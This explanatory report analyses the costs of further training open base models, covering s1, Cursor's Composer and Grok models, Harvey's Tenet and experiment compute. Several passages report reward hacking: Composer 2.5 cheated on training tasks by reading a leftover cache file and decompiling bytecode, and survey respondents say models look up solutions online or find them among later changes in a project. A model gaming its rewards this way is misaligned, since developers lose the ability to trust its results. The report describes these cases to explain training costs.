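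### What the low prices leave out

The advertised prices exclude the starting model, which is by far the largest expense. Training the Olmo 3 32B base took 1.1 million H100-hours, nearly 160,000 times as many as fine-tuning s1, a model of the same size. s1, LIMO and Sky-T1 also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so Alibaba had already paid for instruction tuning as well as pretraining. They show how cheaply a developer can turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model, which is easier than starting from a base model.

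The prices also exclude the cost of training the teacher models, Gemini, QwQ or R1, whose reasoning these projects copied. If the teacher is open, an outsider can use it without paying for its training, so the low price is what that outsider actually pays. But it is a poor guide to what it would cost to be the first to reach the same level.

Good results on mathematics also don't carry over fully to other subjects. Sky-T1 beat o1-preview on AIME, 43.3% to 40.0%, but scored 56.8% on the GPQA science questions to o1-preview's 75.2%. VibeThinker-3B showed the same pattern in 2026, scoring 70.2% on GPQA, where several larger models exceed 80%. Its developers also didn't train it to use tools or work as a coding agent. Mathematics is unusually well suited to cheap training because answers are easy to check and base models have already been trained on a lot of it.

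Some models may have been trained on the test questions, since the 2024 AIME took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The s1 and R1 teams removed known test questions from their own training data, but they had no control over Alibaba's pretraining data. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its filter, which looks for matching strings of words, can't catch paraphrases.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues found strong signs that questions from MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems, had leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 60% of each question, the model completed more than half of them word for word, but it could do this for none of the questions in a newer test.

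Shao and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained the same model by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that training strengthened the Qwen model's existing tendency to work through problems by writing computer code. Much of the gain in a cheap reinforcement learning project on Qwen may therefore come from the base model, and the same method may fail on another one.

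Leaked test questions and habits the base model already had don't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, and tested it on the 2025 AIME, whose questions didn't exist when Alibaba trained the base model. The model scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The improvement is real, but 18.1% is far below the scores that made the low-budget projects famous.

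### Traces from closed models

Because a small number of reasoning traces can be so useful, companies have good reason to protect them. Epoch AI suggested in early 2025 that this might be why OpenAI and others kept their models' reasoning secret.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models on a large scale. It said that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists Anthropic's figures for each company:

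| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents and coordinating tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents' reasoning, tool use and coding |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning |

Anthropic described distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to the fraudulent accounts and to breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

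These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. But s1 needed only 1,000 traces, so even a small collection can be valuable if the questions are well chosen. Most of the alleged copying concerned agents, where good open examples were probably harder to find than in mathematics.

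A developer can avoid depending on closed companies by using an open teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues did this for a later version of s1, which improved when they replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. An open teacher also makes on-policy distillation possible, because anyone with its weights can calculate the probability it assigns to every token. A closed company can withhold those probabilities and sell only the text.

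## How close to the frontier do companies get by training further on an open base model?

Companies that train further on an open base can get close to the best closed models in their own field. In May 2026, the coding company Cursor released a model built on an open Chinese base. It scored within four points of the top closed system on an independent index of coding agents, at about a tenth of the cost per task. In August, the legal software company Harvey nearly doubled the number of tasks an open model completed on Harvey's own benchmark.

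Both projects cost far more than the mathematics models of early 2025. Harvey's training used roughly $1 million of GPU time, and Cursor's probably used tens of millions. Neither company tried to match the leading models on all tasks. Cursor has since begun training models on a new base with SpaceX's AI division.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and for a long time it mainly sold access to other companies' models. When it released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, it presented the model as its own and didn't name the base model. Users soon found references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from the open model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces,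 and said Cursor was using Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge, state tracking and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, in this case Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently it could serve each model to users. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, wrote that K2.5 was the strongest of many base models on the perplexity tests.

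In Cursor's own tests, GLM-5, another Chinese open model, was a better coding agent than K2.5, beating it on all three coding benchmarks. But Cursor planned to train the agent's behaviour itself, so it cared more about how much the base model already knew about code than how well it already worked as an agent.

Cursor learned the stages of training in reverse order, although it could have started by pretraining its own model. Federico Cassano, its research lead for Composer 2, explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that mastering pretraining first, then mid-training and then reinforcement learning would have delayed a useful product for a long time. Composer 1 relied on reinforcement learning, and Cursor scaled up that stage more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining and scaled up reinforcement learning another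 fourfold, according to Sanger.

Cursor did the continued pretraining mostly on code, in three phases. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools the finished model would use. Each session had its own virtual machine, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these in a single cluster.

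Two features of the training made the model better suited to long and expensive work:

- **Summaries.** When a session grew too long for the context window, the model summarised its work and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries too, so the model learned to write useful ones. Cassano said sessions could run to millions of tokens this way.
- **A penalty for effort.** Cursor combined tokens, tool calls and turns into a single measure of work, x, and made each further unit cost (1 + kx)^−q, where k and q are constants. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit costs about 1 and the hundredth about 0.1. The model therefore learned to finish easy tasks quickly but could still work for a long time on hard ones.

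Cursor also had a large number of users, which most outsiders lack. It can deploy a version of Composer, treat users' reactions as rewards and release an improved version several times a day. Cassano noted that this only works once the model is good enough that people want to use it.

### Composer 2 against its base and closed models

Benchmark scores for coding agents depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Cursor tested most models in its own harness and also listed the scores their developers had reported. Where the table gives two scores, the first is from Cursor's harness, except for Opus's first Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard.

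| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks on a command line.

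In Cursor's harness, the further training closed 91% of the gap between K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench and about three quarters of it on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual. Using developers' own scores for K2.5 and GPT-5.4, where they exist, lowers the share to 45% on Terminal-Bench and 18% on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 beats Moonshot's figure for K2.5 by less than a point.

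Much of Cursor's gain thus came from fitting the model better to its product. This helps Cursor's customers, who use the model in that harness, but it is weaker evidence that Composer 2 is better at programming in general.

CursorBench has two advantages over the public tests. Its median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the two SWE-bench tests Cursor examined, and other developers are unlikely to have trained on its tasks. But it favours Composer, since Cursor trained the model to handle the kinds of requests the benchmark contains. Cursor also chose the base model partly for how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and some of the benchmark's problems come from that code.

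### What more training on the same base achieved

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same K2.5 weights but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor needed new tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones. In one method, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model in training had to rebuild it. The program's existing tests provided the reward.

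The model cheated on some of these tasks. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases, so larger-scale training added work as well as computing costs.

Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes within sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how the model's probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce the new probabilities without the list. This is on-policy distillation with the same model as teacher and student.

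Cursor's *Composer* page compares the result with the closed models of the time:

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 77.8% | 82.7% |

The CursorBench scores for the two closed models are from their highest effort settings. At their default settings, both scored below Composer 2.5. Composer 2's score is lower than before because version 3.1 of the benchmark has harder tasks.

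Composer 2.5 scored 6 to 11 points higher than Composer 2 without a better base model, so K2.5 had not been what limited Composer 2's scores in March. But the closed models were improving too. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 had been 13.4 points behind the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, and Composer 2.5 was behind GPT-5.5 by the same margin.

The three companies' models scored closer together in an independent test, the Coding Agent Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from three coding benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63, GPT-5.5 65 and Opus 4.7 67, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *The Batch*. Each model ran in its own company's harness, with the closed models at high effort. Composer 2.5 beat both closed models when they ran at lower effort or in Cursor's harness. Its fast version cost $0.44 per task, compared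 with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort.

This is the best evidence that a company can nearly match the frontier in a valuable field by training further on an open base model. The evaluator had no stake in the result, and the remaining gap was small.

### How much compute Cursor added

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its share at 85%. Both figures for Cursor's share include continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Cursor hasn't published the split between the two. Cassano described the continued pretraining alone as "almost sort of pre-training scale".

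The shares can be converted into absolute amounts by estimating the compute behind the base. With about 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule gives:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The number of active parameters is well established. *Kimi K2* (2025) confirms that Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about half the total for K2.5. The further training that turned K2 into K2.5 used roughly another 15 trillion tokens, but that figure is less certain, so the table also shows the result for K2's pretraining alone.

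| Model | Base's share | Cursor's part, 30 trillion base tokens | Cursor's part, 15.5 trillion base tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

These figures are estimates and have not been disclosed officially. By the higher estimate, Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 took about ten times as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3 and over three times as much as pretraining V4-Pro. The free base model still saved Cursor the cost of pretraining, but that was a small part of the total.

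The higher figures warrant caution because they imply so much reinforcement learning. If Composer 2's continued pretraining used as many tokens as K2's pretraining, about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain for reinforcement learning. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 56 trillion rollout tokens, nearly twice as many as the base model was trained on. The true number could be much lower, because the 8-FLOP rule leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute in long agent sessions. Cursor may also have measured its shares in GPU-hours or money. The conversion to FLOP could then be wrong in either direction, since Cursor and Moonshot may have used different chips at different utilisation.

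To estimate the cost in dollars, assume the following:

- Cursor used Nvidia B300s, as it did for Composer 2's continued pretraining, with a peak of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic.
- Utilisation was between 10% and 23%, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges for reinforcement learning and pretraining.
- Each GPU-hour cost $5.

On these assumptions, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9 to 20 million GPU-hours and costs about $45 million to $100 million. Composer 2 costs about $23 million to $53 million. Counting only K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would roughly halve both ranges. These estimates exclude experiments, staff and the computers that run the coding environments.

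Cursor could have supplied that many GPU-hours. Cassano said it had "tens of thousands of GPUs", and 20,000 could do the work for Composer 2.5 in 18 to 42 days. He also disputed that reinforcement learning must spend most of its compute generating rollouts. Updating the weights takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so he argued that efficient generation should need only a third as many GPUs as training. Olmo 3's developers, however, used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours for generation as for updates when training their 32B Think model. If Cursor came close to Cassano's ratio, its costs were probably near the lower end of the range.

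An anonymous website, Synopticon Research, estimates that Cursor spent $26 million to $35 million on Composer 2. That agrees with the calculation here but isn't independent support for it. The low and high figures are about three and four times the site's $8.8 million estimate for K2.5, so they appear to rely on the same statement used here, that the base supplied a quarter of the compute.

### Harvey's legal model

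Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, worked with a much smaller budget. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a research preview built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 has just under three trillion parameters (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*), nearly three times as many as K2.5.

Harvey used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each large one. The training material was about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with a short instruction like one from a law firm partner, a set of client documents and a list of about 50 criteria for good work. Another open model, Kimi 2.6, graded the results. The reward depended on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work.

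For each update, the model attempted eight assignments eight times each. One pass through the training took 150 updates and more than 10,000 attempts. Harvey used about 150 B300s for two months, or roughly 216,000 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1.1 million, at most a fortieth of the higher estimate for Composer 2.5. This figure excludes the cost of the legal experts who helped write and correct the training data.

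Harvey's training partner, Fireworks AI, gives these results:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Harvey created LAB and LAB Contracts, which count a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Among the models Harvey compared, Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts. Its gain on LAB Contracts means little, however, because the test has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two percentage points.

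APEX Agents and Redline Bench come from other companies, and neither was used in training, so Tenet's improvement on them is better evidence of a general gain in legal skill. But training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15 points gained on APEX Agents. The rest came from running the model in Harvey's own harness, which raised the untrained K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%.

The LAB scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Harvey took K3's 10.8% from the testing company Vals. When Artificial Analysis ran LAB with a different harness and grader, K3 scored 26.7% without any legal training, according to Moonshot's Kimi website. It came first, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 14.2%. The difference between K3's two scores is larger than the gain Harvey reports from training. Harvey considers Vals's setup close to its own, so the gain is probably real, but Tenet's 19.7% can't be compared with the scores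 from Artificial Analysis.

K3's first place also shows that the gap between open and closed models varies widely by field. In March, K2.5 was 28 points behind GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, and Cursor had to close most of that gap by training. On this legal test, the model Harvey started from was already ahead of leading closed models.

Harvey and its partners got some of their largest gains on narrower jobs, such as checking the documents of a company that is about to be bought, where a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens. The best existing combination of model and harness met 43.8% of the criteria. The open model GLM-5.2 met 46.1% after Harvey gave it a harness that let it search the documents with code and delegate work to other agents. Fine-tuning the model on its own most thorough attempts raised the figure to 60.1%, mainly because it learned to delegate more of the reading.

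In another project, Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to extract information from large sets of documents. The trained model's citations scored 12.1 points higher for quality than the strongest competitor's, at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey built both the products and most of the tests, so outsiders can't easily check these results. Still, like Composer's results, they fit a pattern in which training helps most when the model learns to work with one product's tools and documents.

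### Specialists and general models

Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor wanted to use all of that space for software engineering in its own product, so that a smaller and cheaper model could compete with larger general ones. This specialization explains much of Composer's price advantage. But it also makes Composer's coding scores weak evidence of how close Cursor came to Opus or GPT-5.5 as general assistants, and Cursor didn't publish a comparison on other kinds of work.

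Tenet kept the broader legal knowledge of its base, K3. On the hard questions in a benchmark of professional reasoning in law and finance, Tenet scored 36.8% and K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. This shows that light training in one field needn't damage what the base knows in that field, but it isn't evidence that such training improves a model in other fields.

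Neither project therefore shows whether an outsider could match a leading general model by training further on an open base. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a general reasoning model built on Meta's Llama, comes closer to testing this, but Nvidia also relied on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. A general model needs tasks and graders for many fields, while Cursor needed them only for programming, where automated tests can check much of the work and GitHub has a vast supply of programs to build tasks from.

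The published cases are also likely to be the successful ones, because a company has little reason to report further training that fails to beat the base model.

A specialist's lead can also disappear quickly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7, a general model released later in 2026, scored 19.6% on Harvey's LAB. That is nearly the same as Tenet's score, though the test setups may differ.

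### Why Cursor moved to a new base

Before it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said that a lack of compute was holding back its training. In April 2026, it announced a partnership with SpaceX that gave it access to the Colossus data centres of SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. At the release of Composer 2.5, Cursor said the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

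If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, ten times the compute would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the higher estimate, and K2.5 took only about 1.5% of that. At this scale, a company saves little by not having to pretrain a model like K2.5, and it may gain a lot from a larger or better base.

The first result of the partnership was Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the companies started from a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor didn't say whether this was the model with ten times the compute. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training mix was deliberately broader than Composer's, with science, research papers and other professional work as well as code.

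Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model". The news site NeuronFeed reported that Artificial Analysis placed it fourth on the company's general Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Composer 2.5 had already ranked third among coding agents, so the clearest change was that Cursor now had a competitive model for work beyond coding.

Cursor left Grok 4.5 out of its CursorBench comparison because an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. Cursor said this gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Tests that a developer builds from its own work can be compromised in this way.

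SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Grok 4.7, which has an even larger base, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CursorBench 4.0 by 46.3% to 41.7%, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.7 was 20 points behind Fable 5.1. So a new base and far more compute had not been enough to overtake Anthropic in coding, Cursor's specialty.

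When Cursor released Grok 4.5, it said it would keep offering the smaller Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $6 for Grok 4.5.

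## What do experiments, failed runs and skilled staff add to the cost?

Most of the costs given so far cover only final training runs. Before a company starts such a run, it tests data mixtures and settings on smaller models, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. At the developers with usable figures, this other work took 77% to 90% of research compute. At the one developer that published a breakdown by stage, including it raised the cost of post-training by a far larger factor than the cost of pretraining. A free base model therefore saves a smaller share of the full cost than of the final-run cost.

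### Final runs as a share of research spending

Denain and Wu compared OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took the Chinese companies' spending on research compute from the listing documents and used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column below shows each company's spending multiplied by the share they found.

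| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Final runs' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

A final run here includes the pretraining and post-training of a released model. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each model and converted them to dollars with their formula for GPU-hours. Because companies pay for compute some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, GPU prices and any undisclosed FLOP counts.

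All three shares have wide error ranges. MiniMax's depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its documents list fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware it owns.

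These are also shares of spending, not of computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, need debugging or wait for one another, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of the spending would be 17.5% of the FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilisation but wrongly conclude that the share of final runs would be even smaller in FLOP.

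The shares don't give the full cost of developing any one model either, because a company's research budget also pays for unrelated projects and for work that only helps later models.

Anthropic is larger than the other three companies, but its stock market filing of October 2026 gives less detail. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter alone accounted for $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most of the half-year's expense went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). These figures don't separate final runs from experiments,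 so they don't show whether Anthropic follows the pattern at the other three companies.

They do give a rough idea of how much Anthropic spends on research besides compute. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development expense for the same six months at $9.74 billion. Even if all of the compute had gone to research, about $0.8 billion would remain for other research costs. If research took two thirds of the compute, about $3.8 billion would remain, or 39% of the total. Staff pay is presumably a large part of that, along with bought data and other costs. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, but it couldn't separate staff costs either.

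### Where Olmo 3's development hours went

The Allen Institute for AI published a breakdown by stage for Olmo 3, which none of these companies has done. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family of models. Development took 82.2% of those hours and covered searches for good settings, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see whether it helps. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and development another $13.7 million.

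| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Including development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share | Share of final runs | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 4,074 | 68.5% | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,481 | 97.5% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 300 | 92.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 2 | 67 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
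| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,413 | 91.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Total | 1,485 | 8,335 | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning took 7.8% of the compute for the final runs but about 17% of all compute. Its experiments used 1.3 million GPU-hours, more than the final pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter model. The developers tried different reward designs, ways of generating rollouts and training settings before choosing a recipe.

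Pretraining had the lowest development share because its final runs were much larger than the experiments before them. A final run of preference training takes only a few hundred GPU-hours, so a few dozen full-size attempts can push the development share above 95%.

Final-run figures therefore understate the cost of the three post-training stages much more than the cost of pretraining. Including development multiplies the cost of pretraining by 3.2 and the cost of post-training by 12.9. It multiplies the cost of mid-training by 40, but mid-training is part of the base model, so an outsider who downloads the base also benefits from those experiments. The cost of the whole base model rises by a factor of 4.9.

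Including experiments lowers the saving factor from 10.7 to 4.7. Based on final runs alone, a developer who got both Olmo 3 bases for free and repeated all the post-training would need about one eleventh of the total compute. If they also had to repeat the experiments, they would need more than a fifth.

DeepSeek hasn't published what its experiments cost, but Olmo's ratio of 12.9 gives a sense of the possible scale. Multiplying R1's $294,000 by that ratio gives about $3.8 million, which is less than V3's final run cost and about a seventh of the $27 million that the same kind of calculation gives for V3's base.

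A single family of models is weak evidence for such precise ratios. The Allen Institute publishes its research, so it may run more comparisons than a company that only wants a good model. The totals also exclude data generation on the Frontier supercomputer, most of which was for post-training. However, the overall share of 82.2% is within the range that Denain and Wu found at companies with very different budgets.

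The share has also grown as training has become more complicated. An earlier study of Allen Institute models with up to 13 billion parameters focused on pretraining and found that development took about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A project that only does pretraining has one major round of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

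### Can followers skip the experiments?

If most research compute goes into finding out what works, a company that already knows the answer should be able to save most of it. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a developer that needed no experiments could produce the same models with about a tenth of the research compute. Denain and Wu describe how a follower can learn from a leader by reading papers, hearing rumours, training on the leader's outputs or studying a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide where to concentrate.

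If this discount is large, followers should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, and MiniMax is also the company that Anthropic accused of copying from Claude on the largest scale. But Z.ai's 12.3% and MiniMax's share without its video models are both close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence too weak to settle the question.

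The ratio is also an imperfect measure of the discount, because it doesn't change if a follower cuts experiments and final runs by the same proportion. MiniMax and Z.ai spent roughly $110 million and $190 million, respectively, on experiments and other research outside final runs, compared with $4.5 billion at OpenAI. The two followers obviously didn't repeat everything OpenAI had tried, but they were also behind it in capability and had fewer projects to pay for, so only part of the difference can come from learning what others had discovered.

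Olmo 3 is further evidence against a very large discount. The Allen Institute was also behind the leading companies and could read the same papers, yet it spent more than four times as much compute on development as on final runs. Followers may run fewer experiments than leaders, but so far they have still needed to run some.

Developers run their own experiments partly because published results often conflict or depend on details of the original project. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it had to decide what to do with rollouts that exceeded the length limit. One research group had proposed excluding them from the weight updates. Another found that this helped on short and medium-length tasks but did little for the longest ones, and a third found that it made the model's outputs get longer too quickly. Cursor tested the idea at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out.

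Cursor also dropped the division by the spread of a group's rewards, a step in the method DeepSeek had used for R1. When every attempt at a task is correct and the rewards differ only slightly, for style, the spread is tiny. Dividing by it makes a trivial difference in style count as much as the difference between success and failure. A developer that copied the published formula would run into this problem as soon as it added rewards for style.

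### What pretraining requires

The main engineering difficulty in pretraining is scale. A small inefficiency becomes expensive when it affects thousands of chips for weeks, and a numerical failure can waste days of work. DeepSeek reported that V3's pretraining had no irrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) and that its engineers never had to return to an earlier copy of the model. Such stability saves a lot of money, and a developer who downloads the finished base model doesn't need the skill to achieve it.

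Developers keep GPUs busy by arranging the work so that the GPUs calculate while data moves between them. Olmo 3's GPUs drew 620 to 649 watts during pretraining, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to good overlap between calculation and data movement. During preference training, the same kind of GPU drew only 272 to 361 watts.

A company that does continued pretraining on a large open model faces many of the same problems. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with the Muon optimiser, which calculates weight changes from whole matrices. In a trillion-parameter model, each matrix is split across chips, so Cursor's system collects the pieces, does the calculation and sends the results back. It works on some matrices while others are in transit, so the optimiser takes only 0.2 seconds per training step.

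Choosing the data takes a different kind of skill and a lot of compute. Olmo 3's developers used 2.4 million GPU-hours on experiments for mid-training and data mixing, nearly as many as the 2.8 million they used on pretraining experiments. They compared data sources, the proportions in which to mix them, and the order in which to train on them.

An important advantage of pretraining is that progress is easy to measure. When Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, the model's loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily and predictably. In reinforcement learning, a rising reward may mean that the model is getting better at the task or that it has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward.

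### What large-scale reinforcement learning requires

Large-scale reinforcement learning combines a training job with a large text-generation service and many computers on which the model can attempt tasks. Cursor ran Composer 2's training, generation, task environments and evaluations as four separate services. The training run used GPUs in three regions of the world and CPUs in four.

Generation and training run at the same time so that slow rollouts don't hold up every update. But the trainer may change the weights several times before a long rollout finishes, in which case the model learns from the attempts of an outdated version of itself. If the two versions differ too much, training becomes unstable. To limit this difference, Cursor sends new weights to the generating chips after every training step, and the chips can switch to them mid-rollout. Each update changes the model only slightly,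 so Cursor sends just the compressed differences, which take up only a few gigabytes for a model with over a trillion parameters.

The copy of the model that generates text and the copy that trains on it can produce different results even when their weights are identical. They run on different software, and in a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can send the same token to different experts. The trainer then computes a different probability for the token than the generating copy did, which adds noise to the update. To prevent this, Cursor's generating system records which experts processed each token, and the trainer uses the same experts unless they are implausible under its own copy of the model.

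Number formats caused further trouble. Cursor used a 4-bit format for part of the model to make generation faster. The standard version of this format uses one scaling factor for many tokens at once, so later tokens affect how the system rounds earlier ones, and this made training diverge. Cursor fixed this by giving each token its own factor. It also found that fast approximate division made training fail after about a hundred steps in the 4-bit format, but not in an 8-bit format. Faults like these are hard to find because the system seems to work at first and each test takes a hundred steps of expensive training.

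At this scale, hardware and software also fail regularly. During Composer 2's training, the generation and environment services often went down partly or completely, but the training job kept running. Cursor kept spare machines to replace broken ones and saved snapshots of unfinished coding sessions so it wouldn't have to restart them.

Rewards also need constant attention. At one point, Composer 2 began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them. It also penalised the model for creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. With Composer 2.5, Cursor needed monitoring agents to catch the model cheating.

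Other developers have the same problem. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks. The quality they mentioned most consistently was resistance to cheating. In a coding task, for example, a model may look up the solution online or find it among later changes stored in the same project. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

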